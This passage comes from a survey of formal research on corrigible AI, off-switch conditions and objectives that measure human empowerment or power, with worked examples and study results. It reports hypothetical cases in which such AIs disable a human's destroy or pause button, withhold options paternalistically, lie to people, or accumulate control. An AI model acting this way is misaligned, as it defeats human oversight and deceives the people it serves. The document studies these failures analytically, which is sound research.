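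The two baselines suit different decisions. A resident deciding today whether to shut down an AI should compare the last two columns. On those figures, the resident should leave the first AI running until someone has rebuilt the manual controls. Only the comparison with never having switched the AI on counts the dependence it has already created, as with the villagers' depleted well.

Caution can connect the two baselines, because Carey and Everitt allow any payoff function to be shifted so that zero is whatever level we require. If we set zero at what people would have achieved without the AI, then obedience, vigilance and caution together guarantee that people do at least that well. In the grid, that level is 0.6, and only the fourth AI is cautious by this standard.

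The third AI is not cautious even though it greatly helps the residents, so caution is a stricter condition than Turner's inequality. Caution also has to hold separately for each goal. An AI could be cautious about keeping homes warm but not about running a hospital, and Theorem 14 does not guarantee that an AI will still be cautious if people's goals change.

The result depends largely on what counts as shutting down. Carey and Everitt note that suddenly switching off an AI may be dangerous if, for example, it runs an electricity network. They say that an AI should ideally stop influencing the world and responsibly return control to its users. If the first AI had to restore the manual controls before it stopped, shutting it down would reduce what the residents can achieve by much less.

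Carey and Everitt also propose an algorithm that pursues a task subject to all three conditions, but two of these, vigilance and caution, refer to the person's true payoff function. If designers could write that function down, they could build an AI to maximise it and would have much less need for an off switch. Carey and Everitt therefore look for substitutes that do not require the true function, and for caution they suggest methods such as AUP.

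### AUP as one of five ranked objectives

Nayebi's 2026 workshop paper, *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, builds AUP into a design for a corrigible AI. In the simplest version, the AI proposes an action and then has three choices. It can act at once and bypass the off switch, wait for a person's approval, or shut itself down. It can also send the person messages. Neither of them can observe everything about the world.

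The AI has five objectives, in order of priority:

1. Wait for approval.
2. Keep the off switch as likely to work as it would be if the AI did nothing.
3. Send only true messages.
4. Keep the AUP penalty low.
5. Do the task.

The AUP penalty uses beliefs because the AI cannot observe the true state of the world. For each of k auxiliary goals, it compares the expected score after the action with the expected score after a step of inaction:

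penalty = (1/k) × Σ |expected uᵢ after inaction − expected uᵢ after acting|

Each score uᵢ lies between 0 and 1. Nayebi suggests including scores for the chance that something in the environment could still shut the AI down and for whether the AI's objectives remain unchanged. Suppose these are the only two scores, and the AI thinks there is a 30% chance that pulling a lever disconnects a working off switch. The first score would fall from 1 to 0.7 and the second would not change, so the penalty for pulling the lever is 0.15.

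The second objective scores whether the off switch works after the step, so disabling the switch incurs the full penalty of 1. AUP without a world model gave only a tiny penalty for disabling it.

The AI maximises a weighted sum of the five objectives, with weights far enough apart that the safety objectives outweigh the task whenever they conflict. If task payoffs run from −1 to 1 and the smallest possible AUP penalty above zero is 0.1, weights of 34, 23, 22, 21 and 1 are just enough. If the smallest penalty is 0.001, the fourth weight must exceed 2,000. To avoid such large weights, Nayebi proposes rounding penalties up to a minimum size or ignoring very small ones.

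### What the theorems guarantee

The first theorem concerns a single decision. If the weights are far enough apart, every optimal policy waits for approval, leaves the off switch alone, sends only true messages, avoids any AUP penalty, and then does the task as well as it can. This holds even if the person makes mistakes. An AI that waits for approval cannot act faster than people can respond, as Turner's fast AI does, but somebody has to judge every action.

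Nayebi proves that a corrigible policy can leave people worse off and that a beneficial policy can be incorrigible. He assumes vigilance and caution, then applies Carey and Everitt's result to guarantee a benefit. The objectives do little to produce vigilance. Under the third objective, an AI that sends no messages gets the maximum score for truthfulness, so it could leave people unaware of something they need to know.

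A second theorem covers objectives that the AI has learned imperfectly. The probability of failure is at most a constant times the error, and the constant is about 11 with the weights above. An error of 0.01 would therefore allow a failure rate of up to 11%, even though the weighted sum can vary by more than 150. Wider gaps between the weights would lower this limit.

The third theorem extends the guarantee to many rounds and to AIs that create other AIs, if each new AI inherits the same five objectives. But its conditions can be met only if the discount factor γ is below 1/9, so the AI must place very little value on anything beyond the present round. This limit arises because one safety margin, which is always smaller than the fourth weight, must exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times a total that is more than four times that weight.

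The limit on the probability of failure also weakens quickly as the number of rounds grows. At γ = 0.1, five rounds multiply it by 11,111, so the theorem rules nothing out unless the errors are tiny. The guarantee of a benefit is weaker still, because it requires every safe step to earn the highest payoff possible on any step. A better proof might relax these conditions, but for now the single-decision result is much stronger.

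The paper's many-round baseline is immediate shutdown, before the AI has done anything. This is closer to Turner's off state than shutdown at the moment of the request would be, so it would count dependence that the AI creates later. But the comparison holds the world fixed at its starting point and uses a single payoff function, so the theorems do not show that the AI is non-obstructive across many goals.

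Nayebi presents no experiments and says that the framework is not a ready-made solution for current language models. He also considers attackers who overwrite the five objectives. No program can determine, for every such altered AI, whether it will ever violate corrigibility. Checking a fixed number of steps is feasible, but an AI that passes a check of a hundred steps could still disable its off switch on the next step.

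## AI systems that calculate human attainable utility or power

Turner used human attainable utility to analyse proposals and did not expect anybody to calculate it in full. Other researchers have put rougher versions of it, or related quantities, directly into an AI's objective. Most have tested them only in small simulated worlds, though one team has trained a coding assistant this way.

### Counting what the next agent can achieve

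Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, rewarded an AI partly for what others could achieve once it had finished its own task. At its last step, the AI receives

α₁ × (its own reward) + γ × α₂ × Σ P(V) × V(final state)

Each V is a value function that someone who acts later might have, and P(V) is its probability. V gives the payoff this person can expect from the state the AI leaves behind if they follow their usual policy. The sum is therefore an average attainable utility over people, goals or both. The weight α₂, called a caring coefficient, sets how much this average matters compared with the AI's own task.

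Experiments tested the idea in a grid world modelled on the game Minecraft. Two agents each had to make a box, which required wood, a hammer and a visit to a factory that had only one key. In one experiment both agents moved at the same time, and the second followed fixed rules.

| Weight on the second agent (α₂) | What the first agent does | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
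| Below 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 |
| Above 1 | Lets the second agent use the key first | −33 | −25 |

The first agent loses 1 by returning the key and the second agent gains 90, so the first agent will return it if it gives the second agent's gain any weight above 1/90. With a weight above 1, the first agent waits its turn, which only moves the loss from one agent to the other.

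The same kind of reward can make an AI protect one person at another's expense. In a second example, three agents want to reach an exit, and the shortest path crosses a garden that belongs to one of them. The owner loses 20 points whenever somebody walks through it. If the AI gives the owner the same weight as itself, it takes the long way round. If it gives the owner ten times that weight, it gives up 50 points to build a fence, and the third agent then has to take the long way round too.

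The basic method maximises V(final state) without comparing it to a baseline. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also tried replacing V(final state) with the smaller of V(final state) and V(starting state), so that only losses count. Their example is a doll that several agents want to play with. An AI that maximises the average leaves the doll near most of the other agents, and one that maximises the worst case leaves it where the furthest agent has the shortest walk. The version that counts only losses leaves the doll where it was, because moving it would harm one agent. This version uses the starting state as its baseline, the same baseline that led agents to take the sushi off the belt.

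Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues did not try to work out where the value functions come from, or how to compare the rewards of agents who use different scales. Their formula can also give an AI a reason never to finish, because reaching the last step brings a deduction if the others' prospects are negative.

### Empowerment

Yuqing Du and colleagues avoided value functions altogether in *AvE* (2020), short for "assistance via empowerment". Empowerment is a measure that Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005. It is the largest possible mutual information between a person's actions and the state of the world some steps later:

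empowerment = max over ways of choosing actions of I(actions; later state)

In a world without chance events, a person's empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable states they can bring about. Someone who can reach eight different states has three bits of empowerment. The formula doesn't include goals, so an assistant can increase a person's empowerment without guessing what they want. Du and colleagues compare this to clearing a person's path rather than carrying them along it.

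Because empowerment leaves out goals, it can also be high when attainable utility is low. Suppose a visitor to an office wants to enter one of four rooms, and the building's AI can install one of three control panels. The first has four buttons, each opening the door named on its label. The second keeps every door locked but lets the visitor set a lamp to any of sixteen colours. The third has four door buttons with the labels mixed up so that none matches its door, and the visitor trusts the labels.

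| | Correct labels | Lamp | Mixed-up labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 2 bits | 4 bits | 2 bits |
| Attainable utility for entering the chosen room | 1 | 0 | 0 |

An AI that maximised empowerment would install the lamp. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) prove that this kind of failure can be arbitrarily large. They also examine goal revelation, a quantity between empowerment and human power that measures how much an observer could learn about a person's goal by watching what happens. With the mixed-up labels, an observer who knew the wiring could always work out which room the visitor wanted, so goal revelation is at its maximum of two bits even though the visitor never gets in. The same is true of the malicious waiter in the dish game, where goal revelation is high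 but the diner's power is not.

The implication does hold in the other direction. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that if people can attain enough of their possible goals, goal revelation must be above a certain minimum, and empowerment must be at least as high as goal revelation. In simulations of random one-step worlds, the measures were correlated but picked the same best state only about half the time.

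Empowerment is also hard to calculate. According to *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Du and colleagues used a substitute, the variance of the final states a person would reach by acting at random. Their assistant could not beat one that knew the person's goal, but Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues report that in some cases it did better than assistants that tried to infer the goal.

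Vivek Myers and colleagues continued this work in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), which introduced a measure called effective empowerment. It uses the person's own behaviour alongside the robot instead of the best possible way of choosing actions. The measure counts states that may be many steps ahead, and the robot tries to lead the person to places where their actions will have more influence later. Using the person's real behaviour excludes influence they would never exercise, but the formula still includes no goals. Effective empowerment would therefore be high if the visitor enjoyed changing the lamp's colour, even if every door stayed locked.

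### From goal attainment to power

Heitzig and Potham put goals back into the measure. In a 2025 paper, they define "informationally and cognitively constrained effective autonomous" (ICCEA) power as roughly the number of goals a person can freely choose to attain, given what that person knows, how well they plan and how others behave. Heitzig and Potham revised the theory in 2026 and derived more of it from explicit conditions.

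The AI needs a model of how the world changes, a list of possible goals for each person, and a model of how fallible people act when they have each goal. It does not try to find out which goal anyone really has. The calculation starts with one person's capability, C, for one goal:

C = 1 if the goal is already attained

C = γ_h × (expected C at the next step) otherwise

C stays at zero if the episode ends before the person attains the goal. If they have an 80% chance of attaining it in exactly three steps and otherwise never attain it, and γ_h is 0.99, then C is 0.8 × 0.99³, or about 0.78. Heitzig and Potham prove that many formulas satisfy six conditions, one of which is that C is zero exactly when the person cannot attain the goal. They chose the simplest formula and describe this choice as pragmatic.

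The next step is to sum the squares of one person's capabilities across their goals. This sum, N, works as an effective number of goals, and the person's power, I, is log₂ N bits.

### Combining people

To combine people, Heitzig and Potham use

P = −log₂ (sum over people of 2^(−ξ × I))

If ξ (xi) is 1, a person with N options contributes 1/N to the sum. A person with one option contributes 1, a person with two contributes 1/2, and a person with a thousand contributes 1/1000. The AI therefore gains much more by giving a second option to someone who has one than by giving a thousand more to someone who already has a thousand.

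This shape follows from conditions that Heitzig and Potham impose because they worry mainly that people will lose power. For example, P must treat everyone alike, and it must rise when power moves from a stronger person to a weaker one without reversing their positions. Adding an all-powerful person must leave P unchanged. They also want to limit how much one person's gain can offset another's loss.

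Suppose Ann and Ben each have two options. One AI leaves Ann with one option and Ben with 32. In another village, where Ann starts with eight options and Ben with two, a different AI leaves Ann with four and Ben with five. All the options are certain outcomes.

| Way of judging | Ann 2 → 1, Ben 2 → 32 | Ann 8 → 4, Ben 2 → 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody loses power | fails | fails |
| Total power in bits | 2 → 5 (better) | 4 → 4.3 (better) |
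| Power of the worst-off person | 1 → 0 (worse) | 1 → 2 (better) |
| P, with ξ = 1 | 0 → −0.04 (worse) | 0.68 → 1.15 (better) |

Both AIs are acceptable if we add up bits, although the first leaves Ann with only one option. Under P, the first AI is unacceptable however much Ben gains, because Ann's one option contributes 1, as much as Ann and Ben together contributed at the start, and Ben always adds a little more. The second AI is acceptable under P even though it halves Ann's options, so P does not guarantee that each person does at least as well as before.

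Ann's protection disappears when more people gain. Suppose Cara also starts with two options, so the sum is 1.5. If the AI leaves Ann with one option and gives Ben and Cara five each, the sum falls to 1 + 0.2 + 0.2, or 1.4, and P improves. Heitzig and Potham prove that k people's gains cannot make up for the loss of somebody's last bit, when everyone starts with one bit, if

k ≤ 2^ξ − 1

With ξ at 1, this protects Ann against gains by only one other person. To protect her against gains by a million others, ξ would have to be about 20, and P would then depend almost entirely on the person with the least power.

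The formula also gives odd results if the number of people can change. Each additional person with finite power adds to the sum, so a birth lowers P even if nobody else loses power. Heitzig and Potham analyse a fixed group and acknowledge that applying the measure very widely would raise problems of population ethics.

### Combining moments and uncertain futures

The last step combines P over time and over the ways the future might turn out:

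L = −log₂ E[(Σ γ_rᵗ × 2^(−η × Pₜ))^ρ]

Here Pₜ is the value of P after t steps, γ_r is the AI's discount factor, and E is the average over possible futures. The quantity 2^(−η × P) is large when people have little power, so the AI raises L by keeping a discounted total of disempowerment low. As with the novelist's drafting AI, changing the discount factor can reverse the result.

The parameter η (eta) sets how strongly the AI prefers steady power to alternating periods of high and low power. Suppose a person has one bit of power today and three bits tomorrow. Without discounting and with η at 1, the total is 1/2 + 1/8, or 0.625. Two bits on both days give 1/4 + 1/4, or 0.5. The lower total is better, even though both cases add up to four bits. The parameter ρ (rho) does something similar for uncertainty. When ρ is 1, the AI can calculate L one step at a time, and the objective ranks situations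 the same way as the discounted reward in the 2025 paper.

The AI combines power across people at each moment, then across moments, so L does not depend on who is powerless at each moment. If Ann and Ben alternated, with one having one option while the other had four, L would be the same as if Ann always had one and Ben always had four. Heitzig and Potham describe an alternative that calculates each person's lifetime power first, which distinguishes these cases for most parameter settings. They kept the original order partly because it gives a measure of everyone's present power, which can serve as a reward in reinforcement learning.

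The AI maximises L only softly, choosing each action with a probability that depends on how much disempowerment the action leads to. With the setting used in the 2025 test, halving an action's expected total disempowerment makes the AI 32 times as likely to choose it. Heitzig and Potham prefer this to full maximisation because the formula probably leaves out some aspects of power, which an AI that fully maximised it might sacrifice. But a soft maximiser sometimes chooses an action it considers worse, so if one of the available switches would destroy the world, there is a small probability that the AI presses it.

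### What the AI did in a test

The only experiment in the two papers uses a small grid world with one AI and one simulated person. A locked door separates the person from a green square they want to reach, and only the AI can fetch the key. The AI doesn't know which square the person wants to reach, and treats every open square as a possible goal.

In the first phase of training, the simulated person learned how to reach each square. In the second, the AI learned a policy from the power measure alone. Both discount factors were 0.99, which gives a horizon of roughly a hundred steps. In all five training runs, the AI fetched the key, unlocked the door and then stepped out of the doorway so the person could pass.

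Nobody had rewarded the AI for opening the door or getting out of the way, so the test shows that the measure can produce helpful behaviour without a stated goal. However, the case is very easy because opening the door gives the person more squares to reach and takes nothing from anybody. With only one person in the world, the experiment could not test how the method handles conflicts between people. The 2026 paper contains no experiments.

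### What the formulas predict

Heitzig and Potham derive most of their claims about behaviour from simplified games on paper. One of these concerns the number of options an AI would offer somebody who chooses imperfectly. The best number is about

(e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1)

where β is how reliably the person picks the best option and ζ is the exponent on capability. With β at 2 and ζ at 2, the AI would offer about six options. The person would then get the one they want about 60% of the time. With a hundred options they would get it only 7% of the time, so their power would fall from 1.1 bits to −1.1. An AI that maximised Klyubin's empowerment would offer the hundred, because that measure assumes no mistakes and rises from 2.6 bits to 6.6.

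In another game, the AI decides how many times to ask a person to confirm an order. If the person presses the wrong button 10% of the time and discounts delays at 0.99 per step, asking once raises their capability from 0.89 to 0.96. Asking a second time lowers it slightly because of the added delay. The formula in the 2025 paper left out the delay in the final, successful round, so it wrongly predicted that the AI would ask twice.

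Heitzig and Potham also prove that, under strong assumptions about the person's rationality, the AI does best by committing to a policy in advance. A person who knows what each button will do can plan around it. Heitzig and Potham expect an AI with this objective to follow most social norms too, because people rely on those norms when planning.

Some of the 2025 formulas' predictions are less welcome. Suppose a person can attain 100 goals with the AI's help, and at each step has a 1% chance of pressing a pause button and a 1% chance of pressing a button that destroys the AI. In most cases, the AI disables the destroy button and leaves the pause button working. It disables both if the person could attain only about one goal without it. It leaves both working only if the person is very unlikely to destroy it. If that chance is 0.1% per step, for example, the person must also be able to attain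 at least 92 goals without the AI.

Heitzig and Potham call the resulting AI corrigible, but it would fail Carey and Everitt's condition of obedience, which requires the AI to shut down whenever anyone asks. People may also come to depend on the AI, and the less they can do without it, the stronger its reason to disable the pause button. As a remedy, Heitzig and Potham suggest having the AI assume that it may break down at any step, or even turn into an AI that minimises human power. It would then have a reason to keep people able to manage without it.

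The same objective can favour paternalism, with the AI withholding an option because of what it expects the person to do with it. In one game, the AI can give somebody a pill that would put them in a permanent coma. Having the pill gives the person an extra option, which slightly increases their power. With 100 other goals at stake and a discount factor of 0.99, the AI hands over the pill only if the chance that the person takes it is below about one in a million per step.

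The calculation can also favour deception. Suppose two people each choose whether to cooperate or defect, and the best reply to a defector is to cooperate. If they predict each other correctly, one defects and is certain to attain their goal, while the other cooperates and has a one-in-three chance. If the AI convinces each that the other will defect, both cooperate, and each has a three-in-four chance. With ζ and ξ at 2 and 1, this lie raises P from −3.3 to −1.8, even though it reduces the chance of the person who would have defected by a quarter. Heitzig and Potham propose an extra penalty for false beliefs about other people.

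An AI may also gain more power than the people it helps, even without setting out to. In another game, an AI opens a series of boxes that contain switches. Some switches have labels people can read, but more have labels only the AI can read. The AI gives people the switches they can read and keeps the rest, because handing over switches they can't use would only delay opening the next box. As a result, it ends up controlling more of the world than they do.

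All these predictions depend on the AI's models being accurate. Heitzig and Potham warn of "wishful thinking", in which training produces a convenient but inaccurate model of the world or of human behaviour. For instance, if an AI overestimated how well people understand its controls, it would also overestimate their power, as in the example of the forty valves. Heitzig and Potham call for independent testers to look for such failures.

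### Training a coding assistant to leave decisions to people

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) adapts empowerment to language models. Its method, Empower, trains an assistant to write the predictable parts of a program and stop when the programmer has a real choice to make. The method requires only a collection of existing programs, not user ratings or guesses about anyone's goal.

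Training starts by cutting a program at a random point. A language model then estimates how likely each next piece of text is, given everything before it. The assistant learns to write the longest stretch whose overall probability stays above a threshold:

longest i such that −log (probability of the next i pieces) < η

Here η is a threshold that the researchers choose, unrelated to the earlier parameter. Suppose the next four pieces have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2. The overall probability falls from 0.95 to 0.86, 0.77 and then 0.15. With η set to 0.5, the assistant learns to write the first three pieces and leave the fourth to the programmer.

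The reasoning is that a person who types predictable code has little influence on what happens next. If the assistant types it instead, the person's next keystroke has more influence. Ellis and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, their estimate is an approximate upper limit on the empowerment of the text they have the assistant write.

A study of 18 programmers compared the Empower assistant with a strong alternative. Participants preferred Empower 78% of the time. It made 38% fewer suggestions, but participants accepted them 31% more often and deleted 26% fewer of the characters they had accepted. In a separate test, one language model played the programmer and another the assistant on a set of difficult coding problems. The simulated programmer's success rate was on average 192% higher with assistants trained with Empower than with assistants trained by ordinary imitation.

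These are good results for an assistant that never learns what the programmer wants, but they only measure how well people did with the assistant on their current task. Ellis and colleagues did not measure what the participants could do for other goals, or whether they could still write the predictable parts themselves a year later. An assistant that slowly eroded a programmer's skills could do equally well in this study. The method also looks ahead only to the next decision, so the training would not discourage that erosion.

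Ordinary training may not provide the missing incentive. Companies commonly train assistants with a preference model, which predicts which replies people will rate highly. *Who's in Charge?* tested such models on 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies, such as value judgements made on the user's behalf. It used the preference model to choose among several replies from an assistant, and increased the number of replies to see what stronger selection would favour. It concludes that this kind of training may not reliably reduce disempowerment if ratings mostly reflect how satisfied people feel at the time, and recommends preference models that include empowerment explicitly.

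Such a signal could come from scoring an assistant's replies for how well they support users' agency, as *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) does. In one group of its tests, a simulated student asks for help with a topic such as overfitting in statistics and wants guidance but not the answer. An assistant scores well if it gives useful background and leaves the student to finish the reasoning. *HumanAgencyBench* connects this to empowerment and to Turner's notion of power. But the score describes the reply, and a reply that looks educational may teach the student nothing. To find out whether the student's attainable utility for solving such problems has risen, someone would have to give the student another problem to solve without the assistant.

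### Raising a level or comparing with a baseline

None of these methods calculates the difference between human attainable utility with the AI on and with it off.

| Method | How it models people | How far ahead it looks | What it compares with |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Be Considerate* | Policies they already follow | The next agent's whole task | Nothing, or the starting state in one version |
| *AvE* | Random actions | The end of a random run | Nothing |
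| Effective empowerment | Their behaviour alongside the robot | Possibly many steps | Nothing |
| Empower | Text that a language model predicts | The next decision | Nothing |
| Heitzig and Potham's power measures | Fallible pursuit of each possible goal | About a hundred steps in the test | Nothing, or present power as an optional limit |

The optional limit in the last row is for an AI that has another task, such as helping a particular client. Heitzig and Potham suggest permitting an action only if people's expected long-term power would be at least as high as if P stayed at its present level forever. This resembles the no-loss rule, but it applies to everyone's combined power and uses today's level as the reference point.

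Whether an AI has reduced people's power can depend on whether their power is compared with its present level or with what they would have without the AI. Suppose the people on an island have four options each, and a bridge due to open next month will give them eight. An AI delays the bridge indefinitely and runs a ferry that gives them five. A limit based on present power permits this because five is more than four, but people would have had eight options without the AI. On a second island, people also have four options each, but the only ferry is about to stop, which will leave them with one. The best an AI can do is keep three of the four. The same limit forbids this because three is less than four, although people would have only one option without the AI.

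An AI that maximises human power and has the option of doing nothing avoids both mistakes, at least by its own estimate. It would let the bridge open, and it would save what it could on the second island. Maximising total power can therefore give much of the same protection as comparing outcomes with inaction. However, the AI will still accept a loss for one person if others gain enough. Inaction by a running AI also differs from the AI never having been switched on. People who sold their boats because they trusted the AI to run a ferry would have little power if it stopped, but they might still own those boats if nobody had switched it on.
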